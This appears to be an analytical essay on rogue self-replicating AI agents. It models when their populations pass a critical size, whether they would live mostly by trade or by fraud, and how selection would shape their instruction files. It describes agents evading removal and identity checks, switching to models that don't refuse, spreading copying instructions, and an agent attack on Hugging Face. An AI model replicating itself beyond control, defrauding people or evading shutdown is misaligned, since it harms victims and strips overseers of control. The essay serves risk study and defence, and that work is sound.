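This is exponential growth again, with κq/τ as the birth rate and μ/τ as the death rate. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. N doesn't appear in this condition, so a population of a thousand separate agents grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as a population of ten.

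The success rates that Air and colleagues measured, from 0% for GPT-5 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, are rough laboratory values for q. Suppose that each success adds one agent, an attempt takes an hour, and owners find and remove 7% of the agents a day. Then μ is about 0.3%, and even a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts could sustain a population. But the researchers gave each agent a suitable target. If an agent outside the laboratory needs ten days to find one, and owners remove half the agents in that time, q has to exceed 50%. Opus 4.6 would still exceed that threshold, but GPT-5.4 and the Qwen models would not. Whether a population grows therefore depends at least as much on how long agents take to find a target as on how skilled they are.

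In the version with collaboration, all N agents work on one joint attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with N, and a success adds κN agents:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population now grows when p(N) is greater than p_crit = μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in which each step opens up several possible next steps and most lead nowhere. The derivation has three parts:

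1. Searching deeper solves more cases. Each small increase in depth, h, removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so the probability of failure falls in proportion to e^(−ρh). The constant ρ (rho) measures how much depth helps.
2. Each extra level multiplies the number of paths by B, the branching factor. The work needed grows in proportion to B^h, so the depth that agents can reach grows only with the logarithm of their work.
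3. N agents that divide the branches among themselves and share their findings do N times as much useful work as one.

Putting these together gives

1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a population that someone has tested, p_ref is its success rate, and β = ρ/ln B is the collaboration gain. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

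N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

The formula applies when p_ref < p_crit < 1. If κ is no greater than μ, the population can't grow even if its agents succeed every time.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. Growth requires a rate of 20%. Because β is 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the probability of failure by only about 2.4%.

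| Agents | Joint attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% |
| 32 | 12.2% |
| 64 | 14.3% |
| 128 | 16.3% |
| 256 | 18.3% |
| 512 | 20.3% |

The success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, or 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035). The laboratory would see its 16 agents fail to sustain themselves and might conclude that the model was safe, although a population of 500 of the same agents would grow.

The threshold of 463 is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it to about 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. If defenders remove agents twice as fast, which doubles μ, growth needs a success rate of 40% and the threshold rises to about 1.7 million.

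With Crawley and Tanaka's example numbers, growth just above the threshold is slow, although they describe what happens above it as takeoff. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a population of 1,000 grows by about 2% per attempt period. With β at 0.035, the population would have to reach about 315 million before half of all joint attempts succeeded.

### How much cooperation helps

There is little evidence on β for the task that matters. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for its model GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, these values put the threshold between about 90 and about 1,780 agents. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches,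 β was between 0.11 and 0.33. Each fit has only three data points, and many other curves would also fit them, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check.

*Agensh* (2026) tested larger teams on software, giving GPT-5.6 Sol agents a shared workspace and six hours for the five hardest tasks in a programming benchmark. Their programs passed 19.3% of tests with one agent and 28.8% with 128. On one task, a single agent reached 33.9% and a team of 1,024 reached 55.1%. The formula above gives a β of about 0.026 for the first comparison and about 0.056 for the second, close to the values for SEC-Bench Pro. However, passing software tests is different from setting up another working agent.

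The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the returns to adding parallel agents on hard problems are logarithmic at best and may stop altogether. He is writing about whether AI research could accelerate itself, which requires strong returns. A replicator population only needs its success rate to pass a fixed level, p_crit, and logarithmic gains are enough for that if they continue for long enough. Naam's other possibility, that the gains stop, is a more serious objection, because they might stop before the success rate passes p_crit.

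Developers are also trying to make agents cooperate better. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to pursue goals together, though the article also warns of groupthink. If the training works, β could rise from one model generation to the next, and a threshold measured on an old model would then be too high for a new one.

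More capable models don't necessarily gain more from teamwork. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found diminishing returns from coordination once a single agent performs well enough, and extra overhead on tasks that need many tools. Setting up a new agent is such a task. If a better model raises the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% but halves β, the threshold rises from 463 to about 510. If β stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 90, which is the case Crawley and Tanaka plot.

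Crawley and Tanaka themselves examine what happens if N agents do not do N times the useful work. They keep β at 0.035 and change only how joint work grows:

| Useful joint work | Population grows at |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to N | more than 463 agents |
| Rises more slowly, as N to the power 0.72 | more than 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | more than 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | 761 to 2,610 |

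A population can grow only if β is at least about 0.026 when work levels off, or about 0.033 when work peaks and then falls. Two of the five values from SEC-Bench Pro are below 0.033, and so is the average for the five programming tasks. With a β that low, the congested population would shrink whatever its size.

Experiments give some support to both optimism and pessimism about teamwork. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models and found that pairs of agents, each with part of the information, did worse than the best that one agent could do alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that doubling a group of OpenAI's o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 cut one measure of efficiency from 95% to 47%, but raised the number of tasks completed from about 103 to 187. Total output therefore grew, close to the power-law case with an exponent of about 0.86, rather than collapsing. OpenAI's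 o3 completed far fewer tasks at either group size, although its total also roughly doubled.

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) found that the accuracy of groups built on GPT-4o peaked at 16 members. They showed each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and let the agents exchange guesses in pairs. In one run, a group of 4 had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed correctly on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying such results to deployed swarms. A split does less harm to a search than to a vote, because half of the agents can follow a wrong lead while the other half succeed.

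### Limited room and a single gamble

Crawley and Tanaka keep κ constant, which means that vulnerable machines, stolen accounts and computing power never become scarce. They point out that κ should depend on N if they do. A simple way to include this is to suppose that there are R places in all and that κ falls in a straight line to zero as the population fills them, so that growth requires

p(N) × (1 − N/R) > p_crit

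With R = 20,000 and the other numbers from the example, a population grows only if it has between about 570 and 4,800 agents. A smaller population dies out, and a larger one shrinks back towards 4,800. The carrying capacity is therefore about 4,800, even though three quarters of the places are still empty at that size.

With R = 10,000, no population grows. A thousand agents would succeed in 22.1% of their attempts if every place were free, but they already occupy a tenth of the places, which lowers the rate to 19.9%, just under the 20% they need. A niche with room for 10,000 agents can therefore be too small for a population whose threshold would otherwise be 463. In practice, the limit on places may matter more than the threshold, particularly for weight-carrying replicators that need powerful machines.

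The critical size also depends heavily on the assumption that a success adds κN agents. This assumption fits a case where one discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software, lets every agent set up copies at the same time. If a success instead opens a single data centre with room for 100 agents, small populations grow and large ones shrink, so there is an ordinary carrying capacity and no critical size. For example, sixteen agents with a 10% success rate add ten on average in each period and lose about three, so they grow. Losses rise with the population, but each success still adds only 100 agents, so growth stops at about 73.

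A single joint attempt also brings back the problem of shared weaknesses. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, at the threshold of 463 agents, one attempt in five succeeds. A success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8, so the average population size stays constant. But a typical run of ten attempts has two successes and eight failures, which leaves the population at 54% of its starting size. Most populations shrink, while a few very lucky ones grow enough to keep the average up.

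For the typical population to grow, about 27.5% of attempts have to succeed, which takes around 7,800 agents instead of 463. The difference is much smaller if each attempt adds and removes only a few per cent of the population, or if the agents divide into groups that make separate attempts. But smaller groups would lose some of the benefit of collaboration.

### Loss rates that change with size

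In the model, each agent faces the same risk of removal in a population of 10,000 as in a population of ten. But a large population is easier to notice and gives defenders more reason to act. In the example with κ = 1, each doubling of the population raises its success rate by about two percentage points. If each doubling also raises the share of agents that defenders remove by slightly more than two points, the population never reaches a size at which it can grow.

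In an assessment quoted by Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that agents available in February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also warned that the risk could increase rapidly. The assessment is about a company that can search its own systems. If replicators were spread over thousands of rented servers and home devices, no single owner could investigate them all.

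The loss rate per agent could also fall as a population grows. Suppose that a population would grow by 5% a day if left alone, and that a security team can remove 50 agents a day. A population of 500 adds only 25 agents a day, so it shrinks. A population of 2,000 adds 100 a day, so it grows despite the removals. The critical size is 50/0.05, or 1,000 agents, even if the agents never cooperate. When the response team is small, this may be the more realistic way for a threshold to arise, and it is a reason to act while numbers are low.

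### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka say they do not intend the model to make "quantitatively precise predictions", and that it doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold. They offer it as a common framework whose assumptions others can criticise, improve and test. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses ecological models to derive three indicators of AI risk.

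Crawley and Tanaka propose ecological red teaming, among other measures. In ordinary red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and when they test several agents, the number of agents is normally fixed. Ecological red teaming would test whether that number could grow. Testers would measure how the agents' success rate at hacking or copying weights changes with population size (p(N)), how many agents the captured resources could run (κ), and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents (μ).

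The other proposal, population pacing, is to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, estimate the critical size along the way, and keep deployments below it. Developers would have to repeat the estimate for every new generation of models. Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents are used in much larger groups than they are tested in. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published results on security tasks cover teams of at most 16. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had already shown that large groups can coordinate without permission.

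Detecting a small collaboration gain would take many attempts. In the worked example, going from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate from 10% to 12.2%. By the usual statistical standards, a laboratory would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to detect that difference reliably. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take about 270 attempts at each size, though each large attempt uses many more agents. Testing sizes that are far apart therefore makes sense, since a laboratory that compares only similar sizes could easily miss a real threshold.

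Pacing is most useful for populations that someone deploys on purpose. A company that runs 10,000 agents could start above a critical size of 463, whereas a lone agent that copies itself on a rented server starts far below that size and would first have to reach it on its own. The company can also choose how many agents it runs, but it cannot control how many agents strangers run from an open-weight model. For that second population, a laboratory can measure how the agents' success changes with their number, but κ and μ depend on machines and defenders that the laboratory does not control.

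## Whether replicating agents would mostly trade or mostly defraud

### The argument that most would be welcome

The LessWrong commenter expected most replicators to be welcome trading partners because scams, blackmail, fraud, hacking and theft make up a small part of the economy compared with positive-sum trade. The commenter thought this was at least somewhat likely to continue, and also expected replicators to fill any niche that can support a few of them, along with neighbouring niches. If agents fill every niche and trade is by far the largest, most agents will live by trade.

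The commenter expected the first replicators to be clumsy and to live mostly on scams. They would take the money that is easiest to steal and waste most of it on model calls that achieve little. The commenter preferred this to a long period without replicators, because easily stolen money would pile up during that period and the first competent replicator would spread fast among people who had never dealt with one. eggsyntax agreed that early failures could serve as a warning, but thought the harm was clearer than the benefit and that there were less harmful ways to remove the easy money.

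Replicating agents could mostly defraud at first and mostly trade later. A scammer needs no references, so it can start quickly, but lawful work may eventually support many more agents than fraud. Whether it does depends on how large fraud is and how much lawful work agents can get.

### Fraud as a share of the economy

Official figures support the premise that fraud is small. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public about internet crime, records $20.877 billion in reported losses for 2025, about 85% of it from fraud. The reported losses equal about 0.07% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion a year.

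The losses in Asia are larger. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that scammers took $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025 from people in Australia, New Zealand and the countries of East and Southeast Asia, as McPherson reported for Reuters. The region includes China and Japan and has a GDP somewhat above $30 trillion, so the losses were around 0.3% of GDP.

Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the true US loss for 2025 at $148.2 billion, more than seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That would be about 0.5% of GDP, so trade would still be about 200 times as large. The estimate builds on the FBI's data, so it depends heavily on assumptions about unreported losses.

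The commenter's expectation that crime will stay small is less well supported. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or from about 0.02% of GDP to 0.07%. In Asia, losses have at least tripled since 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026). Wider coverage may explain part of that rise, since the UNODC (2024) estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023 included only victims in East and Southeast Asia.

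Victims also lose more than criminals have left to spend, because launderers, recruiters and corrupt officials take a share. Scam centres earn close to $40 billion a year, according to an Interpol assessment of Asia and the South Pacific cited in The Next Web's *Interpol reports a sharp rise in cybercrime and scams across Asia*. Interpol and UNODC may well define their subjects differently, so the gap between $40 billion and UNODC's $88 billion is only a rough guide to how much of the money the criminals don't keep.

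AI's contribution to fraud is hard to measure. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it classed as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. It counts any complaint that mentions AI, so the total omits victims who never noticed that a model was writing to them and includes cases in which AI may have played a minor part. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI could confirm AI assistance for only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. None of these figures distinguishes fraud by people using chatbots from fraud by agents working alone.

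GDP overstates what honest agents could earn, because it includes house rents, surgery and road building, which no program can sell over the internet. Most of the fraud in the FBI's figures already takes place online, and more than half of the reported losses, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a bank account. Agents may therefore be able to carry out a much larger share of fraud than of trade.

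### A model with two niches

A simple model can show how much this matters. Treat trade and fraud as separate niches, each with a fixed yearly income that its agents share equally. The letters c, k and m mean the same as before, except that c and m are now yearly figures. Agents enter a niche until the income per agent falls to c + m·k, the cost of keeping one place filled, so the carrying capacity of each niche is

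N = yearly income of the niche / (c + m·k)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose trade brings in $1 billion a year and fraud $50 million, an agent costs $1,000 a year to run, and a copy costs $100. Honest agents last ten years on average, so m is 0.1. Banks, police and model providers shut down fraudulent agents after about ten weeks on average, so m is about 5.

| | Trade, all of it open to agents | Trade, 2% open to agents | Fraud |
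|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $1,000 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Yearly cost of one place | $1,010 | $1,010 | $1,500 |
| Agents | about 990,000 | about 19,800 | about 33,300 |

If agents can do all of the lawful work, about 3% of them are fraudulent, as the commenter concludes. That is even smaller than fraud's share of the income, because fraudulent agents need replacing more often. If agents can do only 2% of the lawful work in the same economy, because they have no legal identity, about 63% of them are fraudulent, even though crime is still a small part of that economy.

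Fraudulent agents outnumber honest ones when the lawful income open to agents is less than 1,010/1,500, or about 67%, of the income from fraud. In the example, that happens when less than 3.4% of trade is open to agents. With the same costs and the FBI's figure for US fraud losses, honest agents would need access to about $14 billion of lawful work a year to outnumber fraudulent ones. With the Consumer Federation's estimate, they would need about $100 billion, or a third of one per cent of GDP.

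An agent that can work as freely as a person should easily meet that threshold, which supports the commenter's view. The comparison is also unfavourable to honest agents in one respect, because it assumes that replicators would capture all of today's fraud. Human gangs run most of that fraud and would compete for it. If agents captured only a twentieth of it, the amounts of lawful work they would need would fall to about $700 million and $5 billion.

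The table shows only the population sizes at equilibrium, not which agents become common first. Suppose each agent can handle only a limited number of victims or clients a year. Suppose also that, while both niches are nearly empty, a fraudulent agent earns $4,000 a year and an honest one $1,500. The growth formula (y − c)/k − m then gives growth rates of 25 a year for fraudulent agents and 4.9 a year for honest ones. Starting from ten agents, the fraudulent population fills its niche within about six months, while the honest population takes about 20 months to reach the same size, even when all of trade is open to it.

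For those 20 months, most replicators would be running scams, although only 3% would do so in the end. The commenter's two predictions are therefore consistent, but the early period may matter most for policy. After more than a year of replicators that mostly steal, governments might well bar honest ones from lawful work, and the share running scams would then never fall to 3%.

### How much lawful work is within reach

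An agent that cannot sign a contract or pass a bank's identity check can still find some customers. A person can act as its front, clients who pay in cryptocurrency may not ask who is working for them, and other agents may buy its services. It could also do honest work under a false name. When a client buys a good website from an invented freelancer, both sides benefit, but the client has been deceived and the agent has learned to fake an identity. Trade and fraud are therefore less distinct niches in practice than in the model.

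Even where the law lets agents trade, the size of the lawful economy is a poor guide to where the next agent will go, because a newcomer has to live on what existing suppliers have left over. The commenter reasons instead from what the average dollar pays for. Suppose that 10,000 agents with regular customers earn $3,000 a year each, and that the best remaining lawful work would bring in $900. Keeping a place in trade filled costs $1,010, so the next agent can't survive there, however large the sector is. If the next agent in fraud can still make $1,600, the number of agents will grow in fraud but not in trade.

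The same reasoning applies to fraud, where established gangs already target the most profitable victims. But honest work often depends on customers' long-term loyalty, which scammers don't need from their victims. A new copy inherits its parent's files, but it gets a five-year-old account with good reviews only if the parent hands that account over, and only one copy can have it.

The economist William Baumol made a related argument about people in *Entrepreneurship* (1990). He thought that every society has enterprising people, and that its rules largely determine whether they turn to production, unproductive pursuits or crime. Wealthy Romans sought money and standing through land, lending and public office, and left much of commerce to freed slaves. In imperial China, ambitious men studied for the examinations that led to official posts, where they could enrich themselves at others' expense.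 If Baumol was right, a society that wants more productive enterprise should change what it rewards.

For replicators, this suggests giving agents a lawful way to sell their work. In the two-niche model, opening all of trade to agents cuts the fraudulent share from 63% to 3%, but the number of fraudulent agents stays at about 33,300. A person who starts an honest business has less time for fraud, so Baumol's change of rules moves people from fraud to business. A line of agents can do both by making another copy. As long as fraud covers its costs, somebody's copies will fill that niche, however good the lawful opportunities are.

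Lawful work would reduce the number of fraudulent agents only if honest and fraudulent agents competed for something scarce. If a boom in honest agents pushed up the price of computing power and doubled the cost of running an agent to $2,000 a year, the number of fraudulent agents would fall from 33,300 to 20,000. Without such a shortage, access to lawful work would raise the share of agents that are honest but would not reduce the number of victims.

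Conversely, a ban on paying unregistered agents that cut the open part of trade from 2% to 1% would remove about 9,900 honest agents and no fraudulent ones, raising the fraudulent share from 63% to 77%. There may be other reasons for such a ban. A rise in the fraudulent share after it takes effect wouldn't mean that fraud had grown.

### Deterrence when copies are cheap

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice under risk, in which a person commits an offence if its expected benefit, given the chance of conviction and the size of the penalty, exceeds the benefit of using the same time and resources in another way. The state can therefore deter crime by catching more offenders, punishing them more severely, or making lawful work pay better.

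The closest equivalent to prison for a software agent is to shut it down and seize its money. Its lineage then loses the agent's savings and the cost of replacing it. Suppose a scam brings in $30 and adds a 10% chance of being shut down. For a new copy with no savings and a replacement cost of $100, the expected penalty is $10, so the scam is profitable. For an established agent with the same replacement cost and $2,000 worth of savings, customers and reputation, the expected penalty is $210, so it does better to stay honest.

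Becker's analysis therefore suggests that throwaway copies will be less honest than well-resourced ones. Selection for many copies with little invested in each, which the LessWrong commenter expects, would weaken deterrence. This can happen even if no agent calculates whether fraud is worth the risk, because a kind of agent that profits from scams will leave more copies than a similar kind that doesn't.

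In the two-niche model, removing fraudulent agents also achieves little by itself when copies cost $100. If defenders double the loss rate of fraudulent agents from 5 to 10 a year, the cost of one place rises only from $1,500 to $2,000, and the number of fraudulent agents falls by a quarter. To halve the number, defenders would have to raise the loss rate to 20 a year, which means the average fraudulent agent would last 18 days.

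Raising the cost of a copy works much better. If a copy costs $5,000 and everything else stays the same, the niche supports about 1,900 fraudulent agents instead of 33,300. With 2% of trade open, the fraudulent share is about 13%. A higher copying cost would affect weight-carrying replicators that buy their own hardware more than scaffold-only ones. Identity checks and deposits for new accounts could have a similar effect on scaffold-only agents, but they would deter little if an agent could meet them with stolen documents and money.

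Some frauds bring in enough money to pay for even an expensive copy of an agent. In business email compromise, a fraudster breaks into or imitates a company's email and diverts a payment. The FBI recorded 24,768 complaints about it in 2025 and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. One success of that size would pay for 24 copies at $5,000 each, or 1,230 copies at $100. Phishing losses averaged only about $1,100 per complaint. These averages include only reported attempts, so they don't show how many attempts an agent would have to pay for before one worked.

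### Models that refuse to defraud

Developers train most commercial models to refuse requests to commit crimes, and refusals already held some models back in Palisade Research's replication tests. Another commenter under *Personality Self-Replicators* thought that an OpenClaw agent deliberately set up for crimes such as scams would fail, because the best models of the time were capable enough but unwilling. The commenter's own agent did little without asking permission, even for ordinary research.

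When a model refuses a fraudulent request, the replicator still has to pay for the call, and a provider that sees such requests can close the account. This makes fraud more expensive and raises the loss rate. It doesn't affect an honest agent unless the model also refuses to let it copy itself, which some models may do regardless of how the agent earns money.

But refusals reduce the number of fraudulent agents only if they reduce the total amount agents can take from victims. If half of the fraud income in the example can be earned only with models that refuse, the niche supports about 16,700 fraudulent agents, and with 2% of trade open their share falls from 63% to 46%. If willing models can do all of the same work, refusals only affect which models the fraudulent agents run on. Agents running on willing models each earn more at first, and they make copies until the niche is full again.

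The commenter expected this protection to weaken within six to nine months, when open-weight models, whose refusals anyone can remove, would match the commercial models of early 2026. That period is ending about now, though the exact timing depends on which models are compared. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, can already complete a simplified replication test. This does not show that a model with its refusals removed could run a profitable scam for months without help, but the need to find a cooperative provider is no longer a general barrier.

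### What happens as exploiters multiply

Biologists have studied a similar mix of producing and stealing in animals. In 1981 Barnard and Sibly classified captive house sparrows as producers, which searched for food, or scroungers, which took food from producers. A scrounger does well when most of the flock is producing. As scroungers become more common, each has fewer producers to take from and more rivals for the food, so it gets less.

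Vickery, Giraldeau and colleagues worked out where this stops in *Producers, Scroungers, and Group Foraging* (1991). In their model, a group has G animals and a find contains F items of food. The finder eats *a* items before the scroungers arrive and shares the rest equally with all of them. Producers and scroungers do equally well when the proportion of producers is

p = a/F + 1/G

In a group of 100 animals, suppose each producer finds 10 food items per round and eats 4 before any scroungers join it. If 20 animals scrounge, a producer gets about 4.3 items per round and a scrounger about 22.9, so more animals start scrounging. With 59 scroungers and 41 producers, both get 4.1 items and neither gains by switching. Exploitation limits itself in this example, but everyone, including the exploiters, ends up with less than the 10 items each would get if nobody scrounged.

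The formula also gives a reason to protect producers. If finders could keep 9 of the 10 items, 91 of the 100 animals would produce. Among agents, secure wallets and payments that a client can't reverse after delivery would let producers keep more of what they earn, as a head start does for finders.

The same decline appears in the two-niche model, where a thousand agents sharing the $50 million from fraud equally would get $50,000 each, while 33,300 agents get only $1,500. Real returns might fall faster, because victims grow suspicious and banks tighten their checks when scams become common. They might fall more slowly if agents can profitably target people whom human scammers ignore. The FBI writes that organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. These groups still have to pay for guards, food and buildings. An agent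 that costs a few dollars a day could spend weeks on a victim with a few hundred dollars to lose, so total income from fraud may grow as agents enter.

Once agents have money, eggsyntax expects them to get it from each other by both legitimate and illegitimate means. Suppose that all trade is open to agents and that fraudulent agents take 5% of what honest agents earn, on top of what they take from people. The fraudulent agents' income then doubles to $100 million, and their share of the population rises from about 3% to between 6% and 7%. The honest population shrinks by 5%. The two niches aren't independent, because more trade gives fraudulent agents more to take.

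### Why the number of agents is a poor measure of harm

Even if most replicators were honest, the population as a whole could do more harm than good. A client and a supplier share the gain from trade, and the client's share may be a small fraction of the price, whereas a victim of fraud loses all the money taken and often much more. Becker likewise distinguished the harm an offence does from the offender's gain.

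The FBI's figures on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers until the victim pays, show how large that difference can be. Victims reported just over $32 million in losses in 2025. The FBI notes that this total normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of outside help with repairs, so a hospital that paid nothing but closed for a week would add nothing to it. Some victims also report no amount at all.

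Blackmail over sexual images is a worse case. The FBI received 11,316 reports of it from people under 20, who lost about $1.3 million in total, or about $115 per report. An agent that funded itself with such payments would earn very little and do terrible damage.

Suppose that clients gain 20 cents for every dollar they spend on lawful work and that every dollar stolen does $3 of harm. If all trade is open to agents, clients gain $200 million a year and fraud does $150 million of harm. The net benefit is only $50 million, although 97% of the agents are honest. If 2% of trade is open, clients gain $4 million but the harm is still $150 million, so society would be $146 million a year better off without replicators. The agents' own profits don't change this, because competition for places uses them up.

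These multipliers are invented too, and the result would be much better with a larger gain to clients or a smaller multiplier for harm. But even if most agents are likely to be welcome partners, the population as a whole could still do more harm than good.

### Two earlier forecasts and the situation in 2026

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024, when agents that support themselves were still largely theoretical. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email compromise, a type of fraud, would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to a rogue population large enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

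Current figures support the smaller end of that range. Five per cent of the losses from business email compromise that the FBI recorded for 2025 is about $152 million, though worldwide losses must be higher. At $1 an hour, the lowest rent in Air and colleagues' estimate, $152 million would rent about 17,000 processors for a year. A million processors would cost nearly $9 billion, almost three times the FBI's total for this type of fraud. A population of that size would need other income, cheaper computing power, or many agents on each processor.

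METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than others. One good argument for that ranking is that people can run the same scams with the same models, and they also have bank accounts, legal identities and often more computing power. If human criminals would take the money anyway, replicators may add little to the total stolen. The argument is weaker if replicators make fraud cheaper or no longer have an owner who could be arrested.

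A more detailed forecast came from Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, an AI that can replicate without human control exists by early 2026. About six months later, somebody releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others send it out on purpose with cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue instances are running:

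- 70% try to earn money;
- 20% carry out cyberwarfare, at first with money from states;
- 7% have miscellaneous goals, from helping people to spreading a message;
- 3% have destructive goals.

Ånestrand says money-makers have a large share because their owners give them more resources at the start and because agents with no other aim can put more effort into growth. Most money-makers pay part of their income to the people or companies that deployed them, while others spend everything on more copies. The 70% covers both legal and illegal income, so readers can't tell from the forecast whether most of these agents trade or defraud, though many use illegal methods. The destructive agents' share is only 3% partly because defenders concentrate on them, which corresponds to a higher m in the two-niche model.

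By early 2027 in the scenario, the population has reached about a million, and many rogue AIs have mutually beneficial relationships with people. Many governments make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, while some welcome the extra labour. Cloud companies must check their customers' identities thoroughly, but agents get past the checks by hacking, stealing identities, or paying and persuading people to help. Under the two-niche model, countries that ban payment would have fewer agents, but a larger share of them would live by fraud.

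As of early October 2026, a month before the date in Ånestrand's timetable for 100,000 instances, nobody has publicly documented a self-supporting rogue population of any size. But the timetable was fairly accurate about capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, usually succeeded in Palisade's replication tests, and GLM-5.2 completed Anthropic's simplified replication test a few months later. In this year's best-known attack by AI agents, the one on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so they didn't need to earn money to keep running.

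The forecast's prediction about income has not come true. If each of Ånestrand's 70,000 money-making agents rented one processor at $1 an hour, together they would have to earn more than $600 million a year. That is about two thirds of the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025, and human criminals caused at least a large part of those. Agents that shared processors or ran on stolen ones would need less.

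A smaller population could exist without anyone knowing. The FBI doesn't record whether a person or an agent wrote to the victim, and it won't publish its 2026 figures until next year. Honest replicators would be even harder to count, because a satisfied customer has no reason to file a complaint.

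## What selection favours when agents copy themselves with changes

An agent that can edit its own files can change from honest to fraudulent or back, and its copies inherit the edit. The two-niche model leaves this out because it treats the two kinds of agent as fixed. After many rounds of copying, the mix of agents depends less on what their first owners wanted than on which edits help an agent leave more copies.

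### How agents meet the conditions for evolution

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. If all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common.

An agent of the OpenClaw type can meet all three conditions for natural selection. Its files vary because it edits them, and *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that a mutation can be as simple as the model adding a line to its personality files or its history. A copy inherits the files exactly unless someone changes them during copying. Some lines of text will affect how much an agent earns, how long it lasts or how often it copies itself.

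Selection would probably act first on the willingness to copy. The freelance agents make $10 a day, a copy costs $50, and 5% of agents are lost each day. Agents that never copy themselves halve in number about every two weeks. Agents whose files include an instruction to spend half their profit on copies grow in number by 5% a day, doubling about every two weeks. If one agent in a hundred has that instruction at the start, about 72% have it after eight weeks. Even if today's models rarely start colonies unprompted, one person or one edit can supply the instruction, and selection then spreads it.

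*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that the abilities of the underlying model will limit what selection can achieve. Instructions in a file can make an agent try to be patient, but they can't make a weak model good at fraud. However, copies also inherit the settings file that specifies which model to use, so selection can favour settings that name a model that will run scams.

### Where agents differ from organisms

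Mutations in DNA arise whether or not they would help the organism, but an agent can consider why a client rejected its work and rewrite its instructions in response. Such directed changes should produce improvements in far fewer attempts than random ones, although an agent can also misdiagnose a failure and make its instructions worse.

Even an edit that makes an agent copy itself faster usually dies out. Suppose a niche is full, so that ordinary agents copy themselves just fast enough to replace their losses, and an edit raises one agent's copying rate by 10%. By the extinction formula for a single founder, its line has a 1/1.1, or about 91%, chance of dying out. The edit would have to arise about eleven times, on average, before one of its lines lasted.

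This is not a great obstacle in a large population. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article on volny.centrum.cz, reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet about the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of cheap Android devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model. If one copy in 100,000 made such an edit, a population of that size would produce a lasting one about every eight generations.

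Agents can also take files from one another, much as bacteria exchange genes. An agent that finds a competitor's instructions for winning customers can add them to its own without either agent having to copy itself. A trait can therefore spread faster than the agents that first carried it, and so can harmful text. A note that persuades agents to pass it on could spread among them without needing its own server.

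The third difference is that an agent can pass on what it has learned by giving its copies prompts, code and notes from its own experience. Digital Trends compares this to the ideas of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who thought animals hand down traits they acquire during their lives.

### Anthropic's experiment with inherited notes

Zhou and Freeman found that Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, got better at setting up a working model on a device when it could read notes from earlier instances. Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. volny.centrum.cz gives the later figure as 61% to 84%, so 84% may be the best result rather than the typical one.

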